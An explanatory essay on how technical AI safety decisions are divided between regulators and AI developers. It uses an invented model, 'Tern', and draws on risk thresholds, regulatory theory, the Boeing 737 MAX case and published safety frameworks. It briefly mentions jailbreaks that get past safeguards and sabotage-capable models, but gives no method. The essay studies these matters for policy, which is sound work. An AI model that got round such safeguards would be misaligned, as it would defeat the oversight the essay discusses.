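# Who decides on AI safety: how technical safety decisions are divided between governments and AI developers

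## The decisions that make up technical safety practice

Technical AI safety practice means finding out what harm an AI model could do and keeping the risk of that harm within a limit. Most of it happens inside developers, the companies that train advanced models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. Governments also have a stake, because a model that helps someone shut down a hospital's computers harms people who never chose to use the model. Who decides that such a model is safe enough, a public authority or the company that built it?

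In practice the question breaks down into smaller ones, and a government can hold the decision right over some of these while the developer holds the rest. A decision right is the recognised authority to settle a given question, whoever else has a say. International standards for risk management, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) apply to AI in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, run from planning through the identification, analysis and evaluation of risks to their mitigation. For a frontier model, that sequence contains at least nine decisions:

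1. Which models do the rules cover?
2. Which harms count?
3. How much risk is acceptable?
4. At what level of ability do extra precautions become due?
5. How do testers run the tests?
6. Which safeguards does the model need, and how strict are they?
7. Is the evidence of safety sufficient?
8. Who checks the developer's work?
9. Who may release, pause or withdraw the model?

Developers usually go round part of this list more than once, since a new safeguard calls for new tests.

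### An invented model, from coverage to withdrawal

Suppose that a developer has just trained a general-purpose model called Tern. It writes software well, and early internal trials suggest that it also finds and exploits security flaws better than most professionals do. Lawmakers have often used training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide whether special rules apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. US Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records. If training Tern took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would fall under the European rules but would not have met the American threshold.

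In their 2023 summary of expert workshops, Toner and Fist give three reasons for using this measure: more computation has generally gone with more ability, a regulator can verify it fairly easily, and the largest training runs cost so much that small firms are automatically exempt. But computation is only a proxy for danger. A more efficient method can produce the same ability below the threshold, and developers may find creative ways of counting to stay under it, much as some Americans split up large transactions to stay under the $10,000 at which banks must report them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, therefore treats computation as a first filter for models that may deserve a closer look. Regulators also use revenue and spending, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Engineers can count Tern's operations, but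 setting the threshold requires a choice about which firms should bear the regulatory burden.

Another decision is which harms to track. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that the main developers track cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research, so nearly any list would include Tern's hacking. It is less obvious how severe an attack must be to count. Recent US laws and bills concern catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. If a gang used Tern to extort $200,000 from each of a thousand small firms, the damage would total $200 million over a thousand incidents, well short of that definition. Testing Tern could not show whether the definition should include such a gang.

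How much risk to accept is the most plainly political of these decisions, and other industries have set numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires all manufacturers to limit failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to no more than one in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A similar risk threshold for Tern might be a chance of less than one in 10,000 a year that it enables an attack costing over $1 billion. Engineers could try to estimate that chance, though with little past data, but they could not use the estimate to decide whether the limit should be one in 10,000 or one in a million.

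A developer can also choose to measure marginal risk instead, which is the risk that a model adds to some baseline. If a rival's model already hacks as well as Tern, Tern adds almost no risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise gradually and unnoticed when each company measures itself against a shifting baseline.

Because nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably, developers mostly work with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which extra safeguards are required. They set these out in safety frameworks, documents that also cover their tests, safeguards and rules for deciding on release. Many of the entries are what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. For example, Tern's developer might commit that if a model can take over five of ten simulated company networks without expert help, it will stay off general release until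 stronger safeguards are in place. The choice of five rests on a judgment about how much risk comes with that much skill. It doesn't account for how many criminals would use the model or how well their victims defend themselves. A cautious developer would add a safety margin and act at three networks. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave the margin out.

In an evaluation, testers measure the ability itself by setting the model tasks and scoring the results. For Tern, they would build isolated copies of company networks, plant known flaws and count the break-ins. The count depends heavily on the set-up. Suppose that Tern takes over two networks in ten when it gets one attempt at each, but six when the testers allow fifty attempts, supply hacking tools and use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. The same model would then be below the threshold in the first set-up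 and above it in the second. Choosing the set-up that best resembles a determined attacker is largely a matter of engineering judgement, yet it determines whether the safeguards are required. Results can also be inconclusive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 either that new models had set off early-warning alerts or that further testing might show that the models had crossed a threshold.

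Safeguards are technical or organisational measures that lower risk. Tern's developer could remove hacking material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, or add a safety classifier. A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that scores how likely a request or reply is to be harmful. The developer sets a cut-off score, and anything above it is blocked. If Tern received a million security-related requests a day, a thousand of them from attackers, a strict cut-off might stop 990 of the attackers' requests but also block 50,000 legitimate ones, while a looser cut-off might stop 900 and block 5,000. Better engineering can improve both figures, but someone still has to decide whether stopping 90 more hostile requests justifies blocking 45,000 more legitimate ones.

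Attackers will also look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Some restricted answers will certainly get through, so deciding how strict safeguards should be includes deciding how many to tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that one developer would allow its system into service if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry.

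After a second round of tests, somebody has to judge whether the results are good enough. The developer may set out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Tern might report in its safety case that twenty specialists spent a month attacking the classifier and found three jailbreaks, which the engineers then fixed. One reader will take that as proof of a thorough search, while another will suspect there is a fourth. Statistics can narrow the disagreement, but how much doubt is tolerable depends on what is at stake and for whom. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is also no agreement on whether a single unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable.

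Whoever chooses the reviewer of the safety case partly decides whose doubts count. The reviewer may be the developer's own safety team, an independent verifier (an outside body that assesses a developer's safety work under a government licence or private contract), or a government tester such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department.

The last decision is who has the authority to release or withdraw a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a range from unrestricted release to no release, with release under safeguards in between. Tern could go on general sale behind its classifier, go only to vetted security firms, or stay inside the company. Internal use attracts the least scrutiny, although developers often use their most advanced systems themselves before anyone else does. The developer can withdraw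 Tern by switching it off while it runs on the developer's servers, but once the developer has published the model's files, nobody can recall the copies. Even a developer that can shut a system down may not commit to doing so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one framework under which the company "may" shut down a system if it determines that continuing to run it would unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe.

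### Legal means of assigning a decision

Governments have several ways to make one of these decisions themselves or leave it to the developer. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a 2018 chapter from the US National Academies, sorts binding rules by whether they require an action or a result, and by whether they target one contributor to a problem or the problem as a whole.

A prescriptive rule requires a particular action. It might require every model like Tern to run a classifier of a specified design on all requests. The regulator chooses the safeguard, and the developer installs it. A performance standard requires a measurable result instead, such as Tern refusing at least 99% of the requests in an official set of hacking prompts. The regulator then chooses the test and the pass mark, and the developer chooses the safeguards.

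Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan for and control its risks but lets the firm decide what the plan contains. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2001) describes it as shifting policy discretion from the regulator to the firm. Food safety is one of the cases in their 2003 journal article of the same title. Under US rules, a meat processor must identify the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. Inspectors review the plan, but the firm chooses the limits. A comparable law for AI would require Tern's developer to have a safety framework that deals with hacking, but the developer would choose the threshold, tests and safeguards and decide whether the evidence was sufficient. Coglianese and Lazer expect this kind of rule to suit industries whose firms vary widely or change fast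 and whose harms a regulator cannot easily measure. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies the approach to AI.

How much such a rule leaves the firm to decide depends on what the rule requires. In the 2003 analysis, a firm compares the cost of planning, C, with the payoff from carrying out the plan, M. The firm learns M only by planning, so it has to use the expected value, E(M), when deciding whether to plan.

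- If E(M) is greater than C and M turns out positive, the firm plans and acts without any mandate.
- If E(M) is less than C but M would be positive, a duty to plan is enough, because the firm will want to act on what it finds. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals worked this way, and about 80 per cent of surveyed facilities carried out at least some of the projects that they had identified.
- If E(M) is greater than C but M turns out negative, the firm plans willingly and then needs compulsion to follow through.
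- If E(M) is less than C and M is negative, the law has to compel both planning and action. Coglianese and Lazer think this the most common situation.

For Tern, C is the cost of months of testing. M includes the customers a strict classifier drives away, so it could easily be negative. A law that required the developer to have a framework but not to follow it would then leave the strictness of the classifier entirely to the developer.

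Prior approval, through a permit or licence, lets a government decide whether Tern can go on the market. The official may judge the model against the state's own standards or may only approve the developer's plan, so either the government or the developer can still make the other decisions. A government can also require approval for the plan but not for the release. Canadian regulators approve fish processors' safety plans in advance, whereas American regulators check them at later inspections.

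Under liability, the developer makes every decision about Tern, and a court decides after an attack whether the developer must pay for the damage. The National Academies chapter counts this as a form of regulation, since the prospect of paying can change what a firm does beforehand. The chapter puts general duties, such as American employers' duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, in the same class.

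Contracts and voluntary agreements need the developer's consent. A government that wants to use Tern can write terms on testing or permitted uses into the purchase contract. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes adding standard questions about control to public procurement, so that no agency buys from a supplier that has not answered them. Each side decides whether to sign, and the terms ordinarily cover only what the government buys. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer might let CAISI test Tern before release. CAISI's testers would decide what to look for, within the access the developer gave them, and the developer would decide whether to take part and what to do about the findings.

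Regulators often combine these means. American meat processors, for instance, write their own safety plans but must also meet the government's limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

### Formal right and real control

Someone can have the legal right to make a decision but very little control over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and attributes the gap between them to information. In the model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If she fails and the subordinate succeeds, she does best to approve his proposal, provided that their interests overlap enough, because she might choose something worse on her own. The subordinate therefore has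 real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the superior is informed and e is the probability that the subordinate is.

In the model, a licensing office would be the superior and Tern's developer the subordinate. If the office has a 10 per cent chance of understanding Tern's risks for itself and the developer has a 90 per cent chance, the office's own judgement prevails 10 per cent of the time and the developer's proposal prevails 81 per cent of the time, even though the office signs every licence. In the remaining 9 per cent of cases, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead. The model fits this example only loosely, because it concerns hierarchies such as a board and its managers, and an office that distrusted the developer deeply enough would refuse the licence.

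Aghion and Tirole also show that overload and urgency increase a subordinate's real authority, so how much a government actually decides depends partly on its staff and time. CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story that La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Three testers with two weeks to examine Tern would mostly be reading the developer's own results.

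Access matters as much as numbers. Testers who use the public version of Tern see mainly what the classifier lets through. They need a version without safeguards to measure the model's underlying hacking ability, and the developer's test records to judge the safety case. If developers have no duty to report, officials may not even know there is a model to test. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before the government knew it existed.

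Developers' control is also limited. *Who Can Say No?* describes a chain of model, computing hardware, application and deployment, and no single organisation controls all of it. If Tern runs in another company's data centre and reaches customers through a third firm's software, its developer can still retrain it or tighten the classifier, but the data centre's owner can shut off the machines, and the software firm decides which of its customers' systems Tern can access.

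## Arguments for regulators deciding and for developers deciding

Hardly anyone wants one side to make all nine decisions. People who favour regulators mostly want a public authority to set the acceptable level of risk and judge whether the evidence of safety is good enough, while people who favour developers mostly want engineers to choose the tests and safeguards. The two groups disagree about the remaining decisions, and about how far a government can rely on a company's own account of its model.

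### The case for regulators

When criminals use a model like Tern to harm outsiders, the harm is what economists call an externality. The developer doesn't bear the cost, so it has too little reason to prevent it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason not to leave safety to the companies, and adds that the damage could exceed what a developer could pay. A court can order compensation afterwards, but a firm with $10 billion in assets can lose only $10 billion, even if the damage comes to $50 billion.

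Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to holding developers liable for what their customers do. American law holds an electricity company responsible when a badly maintained power line starts a fire, but not when a customer misuses the electricity, and victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He expects AI to be just as basic to everything else people do, so a developer liable for all misuse would be paying for the harms of civilisation in general. The analogy is weakened by the fact that a developer can train its model to refuse a request, while a power company has no similar control over how its customers use electricity. Ball also lists safeguards, such as monitoring for illicit requests, for which only the developer could take primary responsibility, and he accepts that a sound system must make developers bear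 some of the cost. The argument from harm therefore still stands, but it supports a public say in how much risk a developer may impose much more than it supports having officials choose technical safeguards such as classifiers.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two developers each want three more months of testing but fear the other will release first. Neither will wait alone, but both might if a rule bound them equally. Schuett and colleagues expect market incentives to push developers to underinvest in safety, especially if they believe the winner will take the whole market. One reply is that developers need a good reputation, which Ball expects to matter a great deal to firms that sell to corporate customers in regulated industries. Reputation does discipline a company for faults its customers notice. A hospital that bought Tern would notice wrong answers but might never learn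 that Tern had helped someone attack a different hospital.

A reply that is harder to answer is that governments race too. Ball argues against lawsuits partly because the United States is competing with China, and he thinks every month matters in that competition. A national regulator can stop its own companies from undercutting one another on safety, but it may loosen the limits for all of them when it believes a foreign rival is catching up.

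The remaining argument for regulators deciding is that how much risk to accept is a question of values. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined the term "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but can't answer with it. Some of these are factual. He reported that researchers would need about eight billion mice to find out by experiment whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Engineers also couldn't build and run enough reactors to count how often a severe accident happens. Other questions turn on moral judgement, which experiments can't settle. Weinberg concluded that scientists should say where the science stops, and that the public has a right to take part from that point on. A catastrophe involving Tern raises both kinds of question.

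Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, apply this reasoning to AI and conclude that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend to reduce a risk, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Companies already make these decisions implicitly every time they release a model, and they have a stake in the outcome.

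Risk limits in other industries differ so widely that technical facts alone can hardly explain them. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable yearly probability is one in a million under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, but one in 100 billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The Dutch nuclear limit reflects a particular aversion to large accidents. It allows a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident with ten deaths and one in 10 million for an accident with 100 deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Another society could reasonably choose a different ratio.

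Governments often pass such choices to private standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, call the result a democratic deficit. Industry experts, most of them employees of the companies that will use the standards, sit on the technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The public also has to pay to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen ISO standards on AI. They don't object to private standards as such. When the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia drew up safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, everyone agreed that riverboat boilers shouldn't explode. But people disagree about what counts as unfair bias and how much risk to accept in exchange for a useful product.

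A regulator isn't the public either. Ball argues that weighing one group's interests against another's is political work, which legislators should do in the open instead of passing it to a supposedly technical agency. That is a good reason to put the main limit in a statute or give an agency close instructions, but not to leave the choice to the companies. The harder problem for the argument from values is that it isn't clear where it stops applying. Even the cut-off score on Tern's classifier is partly a question of values, and no legislature could settle thousands of choices like that.

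### The case for developers

Companies have most of the relevant knowledge. Schuett and colleagues give the example of elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do in a test. The best techniques can differ between models, and the people who built a model know it best. Developers also pay much higher salaries than public bodies and can give their researchers unrestricted access. An outside agency that wrote a detailed test for Tern might easily write one that misses most of its hacking ability.

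Judging a test is easier than inventing one. Schuett and colleagues think that regulators are, or soon will be, better placed to assess a company's practices than to write them, and they suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Koessler and colleagues point out that while companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, governments have intelligence about hostile groups and about weak points in society. But Ball observes that in complex technical fields, officials find it hard not to defer to the firms they oversee, which should worry supporters of regulation. This is again Aghion and Tirole's gap between formal and real authority, and giving officials access to a developer's files won't close it unless the officials understand what is in them.

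Speed is another argument for letting developers decide. In September 2024 the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill whose duties would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The same month OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reasoning longer before answering rather than from a far larger training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observe in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the smaller version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill, though it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The compute threshold was a reasonable proxy for capability, but within weeks of the final vote there were capable models it would have missed.

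This is an argument against detailed rules about technology more than against rules in general, because a statute can require a result and leave the method open. Schuett and colleagues also think that regulators could already write quite specific rules on what developers must report, because the useful categories of information are fairly clear and companies have commercial reasons to withhold them. A developer's safety framework can also go out of date as fast as a statute, and if no outsider checks it, the company has little reason to disclose that it is out of date.

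Early rules can also lock in poor practice. A firm that must install a particular safeguard gains nothing by inventing a better one, and it may satisfy the rule's wording but not its purpose. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. They also describe how American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants. Those requirements failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the industry found them too burdensome. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards broader principles.

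Koessler and colleagues see risk thresholds as a partial answer. If the regulator sets only the permitted level of risk, developers can compete to find cheaper and better ways of staying under it. The difficulty then lies in verification, because the regulator must check an estimate of risk rather than whether a company has installed a classifier.

The last argument is that a state can misuse the power to decide on AI safety. Ball worries about capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules in their own interest, but he worries more about groups outside the AI industry. Teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies may all see AI as a threat to their income, and a general AI regulator would give them a single place to lobby for obstacles to it. He cites a Nevada bill as an example of rules that would require a licensed professional to review AI output that competes with the profession's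 work. A ruling party can also use the power for its own ends. Hadfield and Clark note that Chinese law requires private companies to maintain a Communist Party organisation inside the firm, which lets the party-state see, and perhaps influence, what they develop.

These dangers are real, but they don't show that the companies should have the power instead. Executives, whom voters can't remove, can also favour their friends and silence critics. Ball's own proposal includes a government commission, but it could only license private bodies and investigate misconduct, with no broad rule-making authority. Such narrow powers would leave officials less room for abuse, but also less room to respond to dangers the drafters didn't foresee, which will probably appear often in this field.

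### An invented limit and the estimate that meets it

An obvious compromise between these arguments is for the regulator to set the limit and the developer to do the calculations. An example with invented figures shows how much the outcome can depend on the calculations.

Suppose that a regulator allows Tern a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of enabling a catastrophe. The developer estimates that hostile groups will make five serious attempts a year, that an attempt has a 0.2% chance of succeeding if the attackers get Tern's full help, and that there is a 1% chance that the safeguards fail and let them have it. With chances this small, multiplication gives a close approximation of the yearly risk:

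5 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Tern exactly meets the limit if its safeguards fail 1% of the time. If they fail 10% of the time, the risk is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit, and the company can't sell it. Whoever supplied the 1% figure therefore decided whether the company could sell its model, even though the regulator chose the limit.

Testers can gather some evidence about that 1%. If they made 300 independent attempts to get past the safeguards and all failed, they could say with 95% confidence that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time. But real attackers might use methods the testers hadn't thought of. The 0.2% is much harder to check, because nobody can stage hundreds of catastrophic attacks, and the best source for the number of attempts is probably an intelligence agency. Multiplying the chances is also accurate only if they are independent. The groups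 most able to get past the safeguards are probably also the most able to carry out the attack, which would make the true risk higher.

A developer could pass without lying, because each of its lower figures would look like a defensible guess. If neutral experts would have estimated eight attempts, 0.4% and 2%, the risk would be 6.4 in 10,000, more than six times the limit. Koessler and colleagues expect this pressure, and warn that companies could use the uncertainty to produce the estimates they want "with an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and give each assessor only one step. For a biological attack, different people would judge the chances of conceiving, acquiring, multiplying, formulating and releasing the agent, so no single assessor could easily control the overall estimate.

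For this reason, Koessler and colleagues don't yet want risk thresholds to determine automatically whether a model is released. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Crossing a risk threshold could still have consequences short of a ban. For example, the developer might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run further tests with outsiders present. This approach is sensible given the state of the science, but it leaves the developer with most of the discretion that the risk threshold was supposed to remove.

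### Proposals for sharing the decisions

Schuett and colleagues would let the division change over time. They distinguish three levels of requirement: legislation, an agency's regulations and voluntary standards. A statute might oblige developers to keep risk at an acceptable level, an agency might add that they must test for hacking ability, and a standards body might describe the test. How detailed each level should be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether they know what behaviour would reduce it, how much certainty companies need, and how far the companies' interests match the public's. They apply these questions to nine safety practices from a British government paper and conclude that reporting duties can be specific now, while duties to test models, prevent misuse or maintain a safety framework should stay fairly abstract. They recommend that regulators begin with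 principles, watch closely how developers carry them out, urgently build up their own expertise, and write more rules as good practice emerges.

Seven assumptions support this plan:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
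- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can nevertheless judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules.
- The companies are rich enough to cope with vague law.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a plan with more rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong. They also admit that the assumption about developers' incentives doesn't clearly help their case even if it is right, because a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also exploit the wording of a rule. The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge. An agency as small as CAISI would struggle to examine several developers closely, and if it can't, a legal duty to keep risk "acceptable" leaves the company to decide what "acceptable" means.

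Hadfield and Clark propose a regulatory market, in which new organisations would do the judging. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.) The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, and each AI company must buy the services of one. The regulator can write rules, monitor the company, collect fines or build its own testing software, and the company can switch to another regulator if it finds the service slow or expensive. To get and keep a licence, a regulator must show the government that its methods achieve the required outcomes. In principle, then, regulators compete on cost and efficiency and can't compete by being lax. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will attract money and talent to regulatory technology, which they doubt the public sector would build.

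The design answers the democratic objection to private standards, because a government sets the goals. It works best where the government can observe the outcome. For self-driving cars, one of their examples, officials could count accidents and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients' cars crashed too often. They couldn't do this for Tern. If the limit is one catastrophe in 10,000 years and a private regulator lets the risk rise tenfold, officials would still wait a thousand years on average for the first catastrophe. They would have to judge the regulator by its methods and estimates instead, and for that they would need much of the expertise that the market was created to provide because government lacked it.

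The market also might not form. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of the proposal, assumes a government strong enough to make every AI company work with at least one regulator before deploying an advanced system. It leaves open how many private regulators there would be, and raises the question of whether developers would leave AI companies to found them. If there were only two or three, and their only customers were a handful of AI companies, each regulator would have a strong reason to keep its customers happy.

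Ball adapts this idea but makes it voluntary. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private bodies that publish safety and security standards. A developer may ask one of these bodies to certify it, and the body then audits the developer every year. In return, the developer gets protection from tort suits (private lawsuits over wrongful harm) when other people misuse its models. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body can withdraw the protection if the developer breaks the standards. The developer stays liable for harm from its own internal use of a model. Supporters of licensed verifiers have since taken a related idea to Congress.

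To prevent a race to the bottom, Ball makes each company's legal protection depend on its private certifying body keeping its licence. If companies A and B both choose the most lenient body, and B's poorly supervised model then causes a major harm, the commission can cancel that body's licence, and A loses its legal protection along with B. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct. A commission might hesitate to use it, however, because it could expose half the industry to lawsuits over one company's failure.

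The scheme would give developers a reason to accept scrutiny without a new mandate, and a company that didn't join could still be sued. But people harmed by someone's misuse of a certified model could no longer sue the developer for carelessness short of gross negligence. Ball offers a milder version that fully protects developers only up to a certain level of damage, for example $500 million. Above that level, the law might presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or it might offer no protection. The milder version seems much easier to defend for the catastrophes that most worry supporters of regulation.

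Ball and Ramakrishnan address a different decision, which is whom the rules should cover. They would apply special duties to large AI companies instead of to particular models, using a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. Part of their reason is that training computation has become hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether to count the computation that generated artificial training data, or a training run that crashed and restarted. Using a company's total spending avoids some of these problems. Duties on the company can also cover risks that aren't properties of any model, such as an employee sabotaging an internal safety system. By their count, only five to ten American firms build frontier models, so small firms would escape the burden. However, a small firm with an efficient method could build a dangerous model and stay exempt. Ball and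 Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the content of the duties open. Their trigger could be used with a light duty to publish information or with a strict licence, so it doesn't settle how much the government should decide.

### Delegation in aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX

All of these plans rely on someone other than the government to do much of the safety work. American aviation has long worked this way. The law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification tasks to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the agency while the company pays them. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated the approval of most of the certification plans to Boeing's unit of these employees but kept the formal right to certify the aircraft.

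The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which relied on one sensor and could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Under the certification rules, engineers grade each possible failure by its effects, and the grade determines the precautions. The limit of one in a billion flight hours applies to failures with the highest grade, "catastrophic", and no single fault may be able to cause one. Boeing graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades lower, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time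 instead of 0.6.

On 29 October 2018, false readings from that sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Investigators faulted both Boeing and the FAA. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, so they hadn't shown how confused a real crew might be. The same year an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. It also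 cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

This is a real example of the problem with Tern's 1%. The government had set a very strict limit, but it didn't apply to MCAS because of the company's estimate of how fast pilots would react. But the case doesn't simply favour regulators. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency issued a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the analysis.

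Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf. Manufacturers may not pressure those employees and must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour for new features on which safety depends before it can delegate the rest of the work.

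An AI regulator could copy those terms, but the science it relied on would be much less mature. Aviation engineers had decades of data on failing parts, agreed grades of severity and simulators for timing pilots' reactions. Boeing could correct the fault once investigators had found it. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues described the testing of frontier models as still more art than science. An official who doubted a developer's figure for Tern's safeguards would have no comparable data to check it against. Schuett and colleagues also note that American nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology, and that nothing similar is true of AI.

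The hazards also differ. Aircraft software has to cope with faults such as a broken sensor, while a model also has to withstand attackers who search for its weakest point. Past failure rates are therefore a poorer guide to risk for models than for aircraft. Authorities around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, but they could withdraw Tern from use only if its developer had never published the model's files.

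## Safety frameworks that developers write for themselves

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to decide in advance which risks from their models they would not accept. The British and South Korean governments announced the agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but it had no legal force. The signatories included OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

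Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government, the frameworks would set the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Governments had a small part in setting thresholds. Companies would take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", but they could judge for themselves when that was and didn't need any government's agreement. The promise of openness was similarly loose. Under the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, companies may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.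 They should still share more with trusted actors such as their home governments. A government that thought Tern's threshold was far too high could tell the developer so, but the developer could hear the objection, keep the threshold and still meet its commitment.

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. California, New York and the European Union now require similar documents, and Anthropic and OpenAI address those laws in separate compliance papers. OpenAI (2026) still calls its older, voluntary framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

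### Setting the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, and the higher one if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists who could design a new weapon. The third threshold covers models that could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a catastrophe because organisations trust them so widely, and the fourth covers models that can automate AI research. None of the four covers customers using a model to hack, so Tern might never reach one.

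OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, would treat Tern differently. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, includes hacking in its own list of "critical capability levels" in its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

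The companies also disagree about manipulation. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules instead. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies had access to much the same research, so they probably disagreed about which harms a safety framework should cover, and each could decide without anyone's permission.

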